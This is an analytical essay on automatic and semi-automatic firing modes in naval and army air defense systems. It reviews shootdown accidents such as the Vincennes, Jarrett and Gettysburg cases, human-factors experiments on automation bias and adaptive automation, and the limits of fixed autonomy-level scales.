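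The tapes support automating the display more than they support automating firing. The captain followed the battle on a large screen that could not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller screen and say it aloud. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screen, and Crowe suggested marking whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, these changes would automate more of the analysis and leave the decision to the captain. They carried none of the risk of automatic fire, though they might not have changed the outcome if Crowe was right that the descent mattered little.

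Bode and Watts, who include Flight 655 among their four case studies, argue that automation has left air defense operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The *Vincennes* crew's role was complex but far from minimal, since they did much of the identification by hand during a gun battle. Bode and Watts also call for operators to understand how a system can go wrong. This fits the case well, because the misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 began with a display that did not follow the track. Fogarty asked the Navy to review its training on that equipment.

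### The *Jarrett* and the *Yugiri*: Phalanx firing at the wrong object

Phalanx has caused accidents in combat and in training. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq launched Silkworm antiship missiles toward a group of ships that included the American battleship *Missouri*. The *Missouri* released chaff to confuse the missiles. The frigate *Jarrett*, a few miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic target acquisition mode. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri* without injuring anyone.

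Of the five cases, this is the clearest one in which a high setting caused the error, because no one chose the target. It is less clear that the setting was a bad choice, because a real missile was in the air and a crew that had switched to manual might have lost a ship. The weakness was in the gun's criteria, since none of the three motion tests that NavWeaps describes checks whether a friendly ship is behind the target. It is also odd that a drifting chaff cloud passed a speed test. The gun may have reacted while the chaff was still moving quickly after launch, but that is a guess.

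On June 4, 1996, during an exercise in clear weather west of Hawaii, an American A-6 was towing a target for the guns of the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* at 700 feet and 340 knots. The ship's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that officials first suspected a mechanical failure, but the cause turned out to be human error.

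The crew's error is harder to establish. They were supposed to identify the jet, then find and fire on the target behind it. According to a widely repeated account, the officer in charge of the guns ordered the crew to fire too early, while the Phalanx could still reach the A-6. Such an order would suggest manual mode, but the officer might also have released the gun too early in automatic mode, with much the same result.

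American and Japanese officials even disagreed about the length of the tow cable. An American account put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official said 100 meters. At 340 knots, the longer distance would have put the target more than 20 seconds behind the jet, enough time for a careful crew to let the aircraft pass. The shorter distance would have left about half a second, making the exercise dangerous whatever the crew did. In that case, "human error" might better describe the planning of the exercise than the crew's actions.

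Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that let an operator look at the target. A camera would have helped the crew of the *Yugiri*, who had good visibility and no reason to hurry. It would have helped the *Jarrett*'s crew less, because they had chosen automatic mode for its speed and stopping to look would have slowed the response.

### The *Gettysburg*: missing data and a wrong decision

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18 whose two crew members had just ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's report, the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

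The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown" and that the crew mistook them for antiship cruise missiles. Houthi forces had been firing such missiles at the ships, and the crew believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

Several systems that might have corrected this were faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on repeated failures of IFF and Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land,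 and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

The crew also knew little about the strike group whose air defense they directed. They had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes.

Investigators held the captain responsible. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved the captain about a month later. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame for failing to assess how much risk had built up across the strike group. In its summary, printed in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates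 did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. One officer on the *Vincennes* did speak up, but that did not change the outcome.

These accounts do not name the Aegis setting, and the Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions before releasing it. The investigators referred to a "decision to shoot", and the crew targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Both details suggest that a person authorized each shot, but they are not proof, because the investigators might also have used that phrase for a captain who activated Auto-Special and had someone turn the key.

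The argument for automation is weaker in the 2024 case than in the *Vincennes* case because the computer lacked the identifications that would have protected the jets, whereas in 1988 it held correct data that people misreported. An Auto-Special statement covering unidentified tracks near the carrier might have caused the system to fire at all three jets. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

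Human control after launch did not help either. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn toward them and had time to discuss ejecting. Someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

The *Stark* and the *Jarrett* are the usual examples of settings that were too low and too high. Thirty-seven people died on the *Stark* and nobody was hurt in the *Jarrett* incident, but comparing these casualties understates the danger of high settings because the *Jarrett*'s rounds happened to hit an armored battleship. The *Vincennes*'s downing of an airliner shows how deadly a mistaken shot can be.

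A simple calculation shows why one setting cannot suit every kind of traffic. Suppose that an unidentified object is either a missile that will kill *S* people on the ship or an aircraft with *A* people on board. If every shot works, firing saves lives on average only when the probability that the object is a missile is greater than

*A*/(*A* + *S*).

If holding fire would let a missile kill 37 people, as on the *Stark*, and firing by mistake would destroy an airliner carrying 290, the crew should be at least 89 percent sure the target is hostile before firing. If the aircraft at risk is a two-seat jet, about 5 percent is enough. This calculation counts all lives equally, which a navy at war may not do, and ignores the chance that another weapon would stop the missile. Even so, it suggests that a captain can reasonably accept automatic fire in an area that airliners avoid and refuse it under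 a busy air route.

The captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* both seem to have been confident that they faced a real attack. Automatic mode would not have given them better information, and semi-automatic mode would not have made them hesitate, since they ordered the shots themselves. Of the five cases, a change of mode would most clearly have mattered on the *Jarrett*, where an operator might have recognized the chaff. On the *Stark*, a higher setting would have helped only if the gun was working and could detect the missiles.

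### What the public record leaves out

Five accidents in 37 years are far too few to show which setting is safer. They are also a biased sample, because navies investigate disasters much more thoroughly than successes. By December 2024, Houthi forces had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times in just over a year, and more than 30 American warships have taken part in the fighting, according to press accounts of the *Gettysburg* report. There is no public count of how many of those ships automatic mode saved, if any, or of how often a crew in manual mode spared a friendly aircraft by holding its fire.

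A low setting also does no visible harm until the ship is attacked. The *Stark*'s Phalanx could have been left in standby on many earlier nights without causing a reportable incident. A high setting can cause an accident on any busy day, so peacetime experience will tend to make automatic mode look worse than it would in a war.

Redactions also make the comparison harder. The released *Stark* report omits nearly all of the investigators' opinions, so Sharp's main conclusion is easier to find in a newspaper than in the report. The *Gettysburg* report withholds names and punishments. The *Vincennes* report leaves its "Combat Systems Doctrine" section blank, but technical experts had told Fogarty's team which doctrine statements were active, so the Pentagon has presumably known since 1988 how the ship's automation was set.

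Even full disclosure would leave gaps. Investigators could reconstruct the airliner's flight almost second by second, and the tapes from the *Vincennes* recorded what many operators did at their consoles. But the tapes did not record what the captain, the tactical action officer or the captain's air defense adviser did at theirs, although these three were closest to the decision.

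## Experiments on supervising and switching automation

Experimenters can give many people the same task and change one condition at a time, but accident investigators cannot rerun an engagement with the weapon in a different mode. The experiments described here tested students, military cadets, members of the public and a few naval officers.

### Staying alert while supervising

In automatic mode, an operator's main job is to watch and occasionally intervene. When Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory for help after the 2003 shootdowns, he complained of Patriot operators' "lack of vigilance" and their "absolute trust in automation". The resulting study, known as the Patriot Vigilance project, concluded that operators relied too heavily on the computer. This was an expert assessment, which Hawley's team supported with other people's research on automation. The team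 did not test vigilance experimentally, for example by comparing crews after one hour and eight hours on watch or counting the threats they missed.

Vane complained about two different failures. An operator who lacks vigilance misses something on the screen, whereas one who trusts the computer too much notices it and accepts the computer's identification. In both shootdowns, people saw the false missile and reacted quickly, so excessive trust fits better. Shorter watches might help operators stay vigilant but would do little about excessive trust.

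Hawley later named sustained vigilance as one of the hardest demands of supervising automation. Research on workload gives this view some support. De Greef and Arciszewski write in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that too little work can be as harmful as too much, because attention slips. Their experiments did not test this directly, and even the quietest scenario had nine tracks, one of which behaved like an attacker.

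Vigilance for rare events is hard to study. If an attack comes once in 100 eight-hour watches, an experimenter would have to observe 24,000 hours of watchkeeping to see how crews respond to 30 attacks. Laboratory studies therefore make threats far more frequent, which probably makes it easier to stay alert.

### Knowing which mode the system is in

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the book *Behind Human Error*, describes it as a joint breakdown that requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. The order that led to the loss of the F/A-18 fits this definition.

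Much of the research on mode errors comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), working for NASA, studied pilots' experience with the flight management system, a computer that can fly most of a route. They also ran an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and kept track of what it was doing.

A cockpit computer can change mode without anyone touching a switch. If a pilot tells an autopilot to climb to 10,000 feet, it changes by itself from climbing to holding altitude when it gets there. The pilot set up this change by entering the altitude, but does nothing when it happens. In an indirect change like this, the person doesn't have the movement of turning a switch as a reminder, so they have to remember the rule and keep watching the quantity that triggers it.

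Air defense systems can change state indirectly for a single track, without any change to the crew's settings. On an Aegis ship with an active Auto-Special statement, the system can fire on a track automatically because the track has dropped below a certain height or crossed a range line. In a Patriot battery that is in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, a track's new classification as a ballistic missile can have the same effect. A display that shows only the settings would not reveal the change.

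If each of a Patriot battalion's six batteries can be in either of two modes for ballistic missiles, the battalion's director has 64 possible combinations to track.

Adjusting to a mode switch takes some effort even when people notice it. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, a dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, ran three studies with 40 participants each. The studies used a NASA program in which people follow a target with a joystick, monitor a system, manage resources and answer radio messages, all at the same time. In the third study, the program switched the joystick task between manual and automatic control after 5, 10 and 15 minutes of a 20-minute trial. The workload was light for half of the trial and heavy for the other half.

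Participants' pupils, which widen with mental effort, were larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it. Their workload ratings also differed between the two periods. The difference in pupil size disappeared over windows of a minute or more. Performance did not change significantly around the switches, though the program averaged scores over five seconds, which could have hidden brief lapses.

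The design does not completely separate the effect of switching control from the effect of changing workload. To complete all four combinations of workload and control, each participant had to change workload at least once, and that change coincided with a switch in control. Rowan gave four groups the combinations in different orders and found no significant effect of order, which makes this less of a problem.

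Automating the joystick task was still worthwhile overall. In Rowan's workload model, it reduced the predicted load by about 15 to 28 points from a starting level of 40 to 45, while the extra load from switching raised the average over the whole trial by only 1 to 2 points. For an air defense crew, however, the timing of that extra load may matter more than the average. In the earlier example of a fast missile, the crew had 14 seconds to decide, so if it changed mode when the missile appeared, it would still be adjusting throughout the decision. Rowan's participants weren't deciding whether to fire, and the adjustment period may not be exactly 30 seconds for an air defense crew, but the result is a reason to change mode before an attack if there is any warning.

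### Deferring to the computer's identification

An operator who must approve each shot can prevent a mistake only by rejecting the computer's identification when it is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to such identifications in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

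In most rounds, participants then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice would have agreed with their first answer about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed. This does not prove that they trusted the advice too much, because people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round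 wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after an AI's advice. They would do so 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. The pattern is plausible, but the estimate for the most knowledgeable depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

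In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The figures on advice below are from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
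|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right, share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |

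The cadets were clearly less likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they answered three years later, when AI was much more familiar. They were also better at the task, but skill is a less likely explanation because the adjusted estimates account for practice scores, as well as age, sex and attitudes to AI.

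Kahn and colleagues call the fifth row "algorithm aversion", meaning unjustified distrust of a machine, but the row probably overstates that distrust. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to reject.

They also cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The official inquiry does not support that account, because the computer had correct data about the flight but had not identified it as an airliner.

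How far an operator should defer depends on how reliable the computer is. Suppose the operator identifies 77 percent of aircraft correctly, as the cadets did in practice, the computer identifies 99 percent correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the probability that the computer is right is

(0.99 × 0.23)/(0.99 × 0.23 + 0.01 × 0.77),

or about 97 percent. An operator who always sides with the computer will make the fewest mistakes, but will provide no protection in the cases where the computer is wrong. To do better, the operator needs information that the computer lacks. In the experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, so a cadet who ignored it would usually have done better than one who followed it.

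Real systems are right much more often, which may make their errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Crews may therefore defer to their systems more than the cadets did.

Participants in the experiments also saw a picture and made up their own minds before they received any advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no first impression of its own to defend, because the computer had already labeled the symbol as a missile when the crew saw it. The experiments also could not test what happens when a computer fails to raise an alarm, as when Iron Dome wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field.

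### Sharing the tracks between people and machine

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organization, tried to give naval officers more help in busy periods without automating everything. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) starts from the problem that fewer people have to handle more information. Those people may be overwhelmed when a lot is happening, and may know too little about the situation when a quiet period ends.

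In the Dutch design, the operator and the machine each assess every track, including its type and identity. The machine maintains its own assessment even when the operator is doing the work. For each task, the division of work has four levels and can vary from track to track.

| Level | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its view on request | Decides and acts |
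| Consent | Also points out where the two views differ | Decides and acts |
| Veto | Acts on its own view and reports what it is doing | Can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task completely | Nothing |

An officer could leave routine airliners to the machine and handle the doubtful tracks personally. Comparing the officer's assessment with the machine's is also useful. On the *Vincennes*, it might have drawn attention to the conflict between the crew's belief that it was tracking an F-14 and the civilian reply that the computer had recorded. It would have been less helpful to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the machine's assessment was wrong.

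Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, who had several years of operational experience, tested a version of this system in a simulator. Each scenario lasted about 20 minutes and involved either conventional warfare or a search for smugglers with a possible terrorist attack. The participants performed clearly better when the system adjusted the division of work, but reported no difference in workload or trust. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which apparently describes the same experiment, reports an "efficiency effect" of 60 percent overall and 65 percent in the more complicated scenarios.

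This is the best evidence here that adjustable automation can help trained people, but greater efficiency doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong shots. The researchers, who were evaluating a system they had developed, found no negative side effects, but eight people are too few to rule out rare ones. Even if all eight had completed four scenarios with the adaptive system, a mistake that happens once in 100 runs would have had a 72 percent chance of never appearing.

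### Who should trigger the change

In the Dutch experiment, the system decided when to take over work. An operator could make that decision instead, as Patriot and Aegis crews do when they change a setting. De Greef and Arciszewski argue against relying on the operator for this, because an overloaded operator will probably neglect the extra task of asking for help.

Another reason is that people who cope by doing less may not realize that they need help. In their runs without adaptive automation, the officers and assistants took longer to respond and left more tracks unidentified in the smuggling scenarios, which had more ambiguous tracks, but did not rate their workload as higher. They had apparently kept it comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship. One of them admitted that he should have given the highest rating for much of the time, since he had not finished his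 work.

A system that triggers the change has to detect the overload in some other way, and each method has its own weakness.

| What starts the change | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator asks | The operator knows that the change has happened | May be too busy to ask, or not feel overloaded |
| A supervisor decides | Has attention to spare | Needs a way to see that the operator is struggling |
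| An event, such as a missile crossing a set range | The crew can know the rule in advance | Takes no account of how busy the operator is |
| The operator responds slowly | Measures performance directly | Reacts late and has few responses to measure |
| The number of difficult tracks rises | Can give warning before performance drops | Does not measure how well this operator is coping |
| Heart rate or other bodily signs change | Needs no answer from the operator | Lags behind, and may reflect extra effort rather than failure |

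In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) examined slow responses as a trigger for help, using recordings from eight Dutch warfare officers. One officer took an average of 32.9 seconds to acknowledge a signal from the system, and they set the trigger at 35.9 seconds. In one scenario, this officer received 21 signals and responded to seven slowly enough to trigger help. Twelve responses were unusually fast by the same standard, and only two were in the normal band.

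The band was so narrow because it used the standard error, which measures the precision of the officer's estimated average rather than how much single responses normally vary. A wider band would give fewer false triggers but might miss a real overload. The signals also came about 70 seconds apart on average, so a missile first detected 36 seconds away could arrive between two of them. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that designing a trigger is difficult. They proposed combining response times with the number and type of tracks, and predicting how many tracks would soon enter an operator's sector.

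In a separate experiment, 18 university students identified every ship and aircraft near a simulated warship and defended the warship against attackers. The three scenarios had 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students' workload ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. The number and behavior of tracks together predicted how hard the work felt to these students, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because both changed in each scenario.

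The main argument against letting the system decide is that it creates another indirect mode change when the operator is busiest. Veltman and Jansen (2006), in *The role of operator state assessment in adaptive automation*, add that operators constantly adapt to their task, so the combination may become unstable if the task also adapts to them. For example, an operator slows down to be careful, and the system takes over some tracks. When the operator speeds up, the system hands the tracks back just as the next raid begins. If Rowan's result applies, each exchange would also add about half a minute of extra effort.

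The Dutch experiment compared an adaptive system with one that did not adapt, so it does not settle which approach is better. De Greef and Arciszewski do cite a 2006 laboratory study in which Bailey and colleagues compared a system that responded to brain activity with one that people switched by hand. They count it among the studies in which adaptive automation helped, but they avoided physiological triggers in their own work because such triggers are difficult to use in naval command.

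A trigger based on events seems the most suitable for the decision to fire. A captain could decide beforehand that the machine will engage any hostile missile that nobody has engaged by a certain distance. The crew would know the rule, and the captain would still have authorized it. An Auto-Special doctrine statement with a range condition already works much like this. Triggers based on workload are easier to accept for sorting routine traffic, because a mistake need not launch a missile.

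### From a 20-minute scenario to a real watch

A naval watch lasts eight hours, according to De Greef and Arciszewski, but the Dutch officers' scenarios and Rowan's trials in the third study lasted about 20 minutes, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their whole survey. People in a short trial also know that something is likely to happen. No experiment described here reproduces the experience of a crew that has gone months without an attack and has learned to expect another quiet night.

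The stakes were low as well. The Dutch students received 40 euros, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course total. Nobody had to fear that a missed missile would kill them or that they would kill a friendly pilot. Such fear might make an operator quicker to approve a shot or less able to question a wrong track, but these experiments cannot show how large either effect would be.

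Most participants also worked alone. In the harder Dutch scenarios, the warfare officers left more signals waiting than the assistants did. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers concentrated on the difficult tracks and left the easy ones to an assistant, as they would at sea, although no assistant was there. In a real crew, a colleague could have handled the easy tracks or questioned a mistake, though colleagues can also spread a mistake, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

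A navy could get closer to real conditions by inserting simulated tracks into ordinary watches over several months, with the weapons disabled. That would test tired crews who were not expecting an attack, but it could not reproduce the fear of a real one. Crews used to simulated missiles might also mistake a real missile for another test.

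## Whether a fixed autonomy level can describe such systems

Experimenters choose and record the mode each participant uses, but researchers who survey weapons in service seldom know which mode a crew is using. For a system with several modes, they have to decide whether to record the highest one it offers, the one its crews usually choose, or the one in use at a particular moment. The three main surveys mostly record what a system can do in its highest mode.

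### What the surveys recorded

The largest dataset is in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It covers 381 military systems that 12 arms-producing countries had deployed or were developing, including 56 air defense systems. The researchers looked for at least three independent sources on each system and graded how reliable the information was.

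Of the 381 systems, 154 automate some part of targeting. SIPRI counted 49 that can engage a target without an operator's direct involvement and 50 that only help an operator decide. Another 24 find targets but are unarmed or appear to be. SIPRI could not tell whether the remaining 31 can engage by themselves. Most of those 31 are among the 56 air defense systems, so public sources left even the highest mode unclear for more than a quarter of that group.

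These are counts of capacity. A Patriot battery would fit either description, depending on its mode that day.

In the text of its report, SIPRI assumes that close-in guns such as Phalanx normally run in automatic mode because they are the last line of defense. This is reasonable, but the *Stark*'s Phalanx was in standby when missiles hit the ship. For Patriot and Iron Dome, SIPRI expects the choice of mode to depend on the threat and the circumstances. It also reports that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defense against antiship cruise missiles. This is consistent with Captain Galluch's account, but SIPRI's source is a 2005 conference paper about simulation models. SIPRI acknowledged that it had too little information to compare systems in detail.

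Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, compiled a second dataset of 284 weapons. According to Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for more data because diplomats discussing autonomous weapons kept referring to the same two or three systems. Roff looked at deployed weapons from the leading manufacturers in the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany, so her dataset leaves out Israeli weapons, including Iron Dome.

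Roff recorded whether each weapon had each of about 20 capabilities, such as homing, navigation, target identification and firing. She then combined these variables into three indices: self-mobility (moving by itself), self-direction (mainly identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two indices, and few if any had self-determination capabilities.

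Three indices are more informative than one level, but they are just as fixed. Twenty yes-or-no variables allow about a million combinations, but none of the variables changes when a crew activates a doctrine statement, so an Aegis ship with no doctrine active would get the same scores as one in Auto-Special.

Roff's treatment of weapons with several modes is also hard to check. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats by Roff and Moyes, came with a spreadsheet of such weapons, but Bode and Watts found that Arizona State University no longer offered the full dataset for download.

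In a separate catalogue, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, Watts and Bode (2021) describe 28 systems in words instead of coding them. Eleven are close-in weapons, 11 defend a wider area and six are built against ballistic missiles. Where they could find figures, they added two rough indicators of how much room a human has to exercise control. One is the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode, which is about six seconds for several of the close-in weapons. The other is the number of targets the system can track or engage at once. Both indicators describe what the machine can do, and the response time applies only to its highest mode.

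A written description lets readers see where sources disagree. The Patriot entry, which Bode and Watts reprint, quotes the think tank CSIS calling the system "nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision requiring human interaction". According to the BBC, Patriot can be automated but an operator can override it. Another think tank's study classes it as a "human-supervised autonomous weapon". The first description fits semi-automatic mode and the other two fit automatic mode, so they don't necessarily conflict. A researcher who reduced them to one number would lose some correct information.

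| Survey | Highest mode available | Usual mode | Mode in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | Coded, where sources allow | Discussed for a few systems, partly by assumption | Not recorded |
| Roff | Coded as capabilities present or absent | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Watts and Bode | Described, with sources | Not recorded systematically | Not recorded, though their report discusses some accidents |

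The catalogue warns that it lacks information on crews' rules of engagement, and that forces may not use every automated capability their systems have.

### One ship, 512 possible states

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of what to record matters. Suppose a ship faces aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, and its crew can put each of these four threat classes under any of the four Aegis settings. That gives 4⁴, or 256, possible assignments. A firing cutout like the Fire Inhibit Switch, which can be on or off, doubles the total to 512 possible states.

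The settings can be numbered from 1 for manual to 4 for Auto-Special. The ship normally sails with everything in manual. On the night in this example, the crew expects a raid by drones and cruise missiles, and a higher headquarters has reserved the decision to fire at ballistic missiles.

| Threat class | Highest setting available | Usual setting | Setting tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4 | 1 | 2 |
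| Drones | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cruise missiles | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Ballistic missiles | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Ship's score, taking the highest entry** | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Ship's score, taking the average** | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Scoring by the highest setting available gives a 4 in all 512 states. That score is stable and easy to check, but it would be the same if the crew never used Auto-Special.

Scoring the ship by its usual setting gives it a 1, even while Auto-Special is active. If the crew activates Auto-Special for a total of 20 hours in a 180-day deployment, it is in use less than half a percent of the time. An analyst could fairly call the ship manually operated, but any launch without human authorization would happen during those 20 hours.

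Scoring a ship by its current settings also requires a rule for combining the four threat classes. If the rule is to take the highest level, the ship scores 4 whenever at least one class is in Auto-Special, as in 175 of the 256 possible assignments (all except the 3⁴, or 81, that don't use it). A ship that fires automatically only at cruise missiles would then get the same score as one that fires automatically at all four classes.

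The problem with the average is that the steps between levels are not equal. Moving from 2 to 3 shifts some of the preparation to the computer, whereas moving from 3 to 4 removes the need for a human to authorize the shot. A ship with aircraft and drones in Auto-Special and both kinds of missile in manual would also average 2.5, but it would be far more dangerous to a friendly pilot than the ship in the table.

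None of these scores reflects the cutout. While it is on, the computer cannot fire, whatever the settings. The ship can fire without further human action in only 175 of its 512 states, about a third.

### What a level leaves out

Some writers use "sliding autonomy" for systems that can move back and forth between levels. The term is accurate for Aegis and Patriot, but it doesn't specify how far or how fast the setting can change, or who changes it. In 2012, the Defense Science Board called defining levels of autonomy a waste of time and money. SIPRI later concluded that treating autonomy as a general attribute of a weapon is "imprecise and potentially misleading".

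SIPRI prefers to examine autonomy one function at a time, because a weapon that navigates by itself raises fewer concerns than one that chooses its own targets. This approach works well for drones but helps less with air defense systems, where autonomy serves only targeting. An analyst has to divide targeting into finer steps, such as identification and the decision to fire, to see that a Patriot crew can automate one without the other.

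Even a correct description of every step can be out of date within seconds. A crew can activate a prepared Aegis package with one button, so a morning inspection would reveal little about the ship's settings that night. Other controls can also change what a mode does without changing the mode itself. Patriot's automatic mode has no immediate effect while the launchers are on standby, and its 1987 version gave operators anywhere from no time to 30 seconds to object.

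Hawley argues that poor training makes a system fully automated in practice, which would be an objection to fixed autonomy levels even if the settings never changed. He says crews trained by rote become brittle in the same way as the computer's algorithms. They perform well in standard situations, where the computer is usually right anyway, but fail in the unusual ones where it needs correcting. Requiring them to approve each shot therefore prevents few errors.

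Suppose a computer wrongly labels ten friendly aircraft as hostile over the course of a war. One crew approves whatever the computer proposes. Another has practiced on difficult cases and catches six of the ten errors when it has to authorize each shot, but only three when it has to interrupt an automatic launch in time. With these invented figures, the first crew would fire at all ten aircraft in either mode, while the second would fire at four when authorizing each shot and seven when launches are automatic.

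| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Crew that approves everything | 10 | 10 |
| Crew that has practiced on difficult cases | 4 | 7 |

Hawley argues that the mode makes no difference to these errors when the crew is untrained. A trained crew in automatic mode is safer than an untrained crew in semi-automatic mode, but a scale that ranks systems by mode alone would rate the trained crew's system as more dangerous.

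Hawley's claim is too strong if it means that the modes become identical, because it holds only if the crew presses the button. If an untrained crew freezes or leaves the console, a system in semi-automatic mode does not fire, and the ship or base it is defending could be lost. In automatic mode, the system fires anyway and could shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Hawley's point would also be difficult to turn into a better scale, because an analyst would need to know when training is adequate. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise nearly autonomous systems.

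He also questions whether more automation always means more danger. He places current systems in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation reliable enough to need no help. In that range, operators must still intervene at critical moments but have so little to do that they don't stay ready. If he is right, a level 6 system could be more dangerous than a fully manual one or a hypothetical level 10 system that never made a mistake. A system's level would then be a poor guide to its risk, even if everyone agreed on how to assign levels.

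Paul Scharre has described how the same setting can become much more dangerous when the crew leaves. In an interview with Army AL&T, a U.S. Army magazine, he responded to people who think autonomous weapons are nothing new because Aegis already has an automatic mode. He asked readers to imagine putting a ship in full Auto-Special, pointing it at enemy territory and having everyone get off. Aegis and Patriot crews have had accidents, he said, but they can reassert control immediately, which would be impossible with no one aboard.

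The comparison is persuasive, though "immediately" is optimistic. Suppose a badly written statement matches ten friendly jets returning one minute apart. The abandoned ship would fire at all ten. A crew that needed 90 seconds to recognize the mistake would fire at two, and one that needed almost five minutes, about as long as the *Gettysburg*'s watch went without an order to cease fire, would fire at five. Supervision in automatic mode may not save the first aircraft, but it limits how many more the ship fires at. That limit depends on how quickly the crew notices the mistake, which can't be determined from any mode setting.

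### The case for fixed levels

Defenders of fixed levels can accept most of this criticism and still have a good case, because they could avoid much of the problem by assigning a level to each mode instead of to the weapon. Patriot itself would then have no level, but on Sheridan and Verplank's scale its semi-automatic mode would be at level 5 and its automatic mode at level 6 or 7. The level would change when the crew switched modes, but the scale would still apply.

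This answers the objection that settings change, and it would have made the conflicting descriptions of Patriot easier to reconcile. It only partly answers the objection about other controls, because the same automatic mode moves from level 6 toward level 7 as the crew shortens the override time. An analyst would have to record that time as well.

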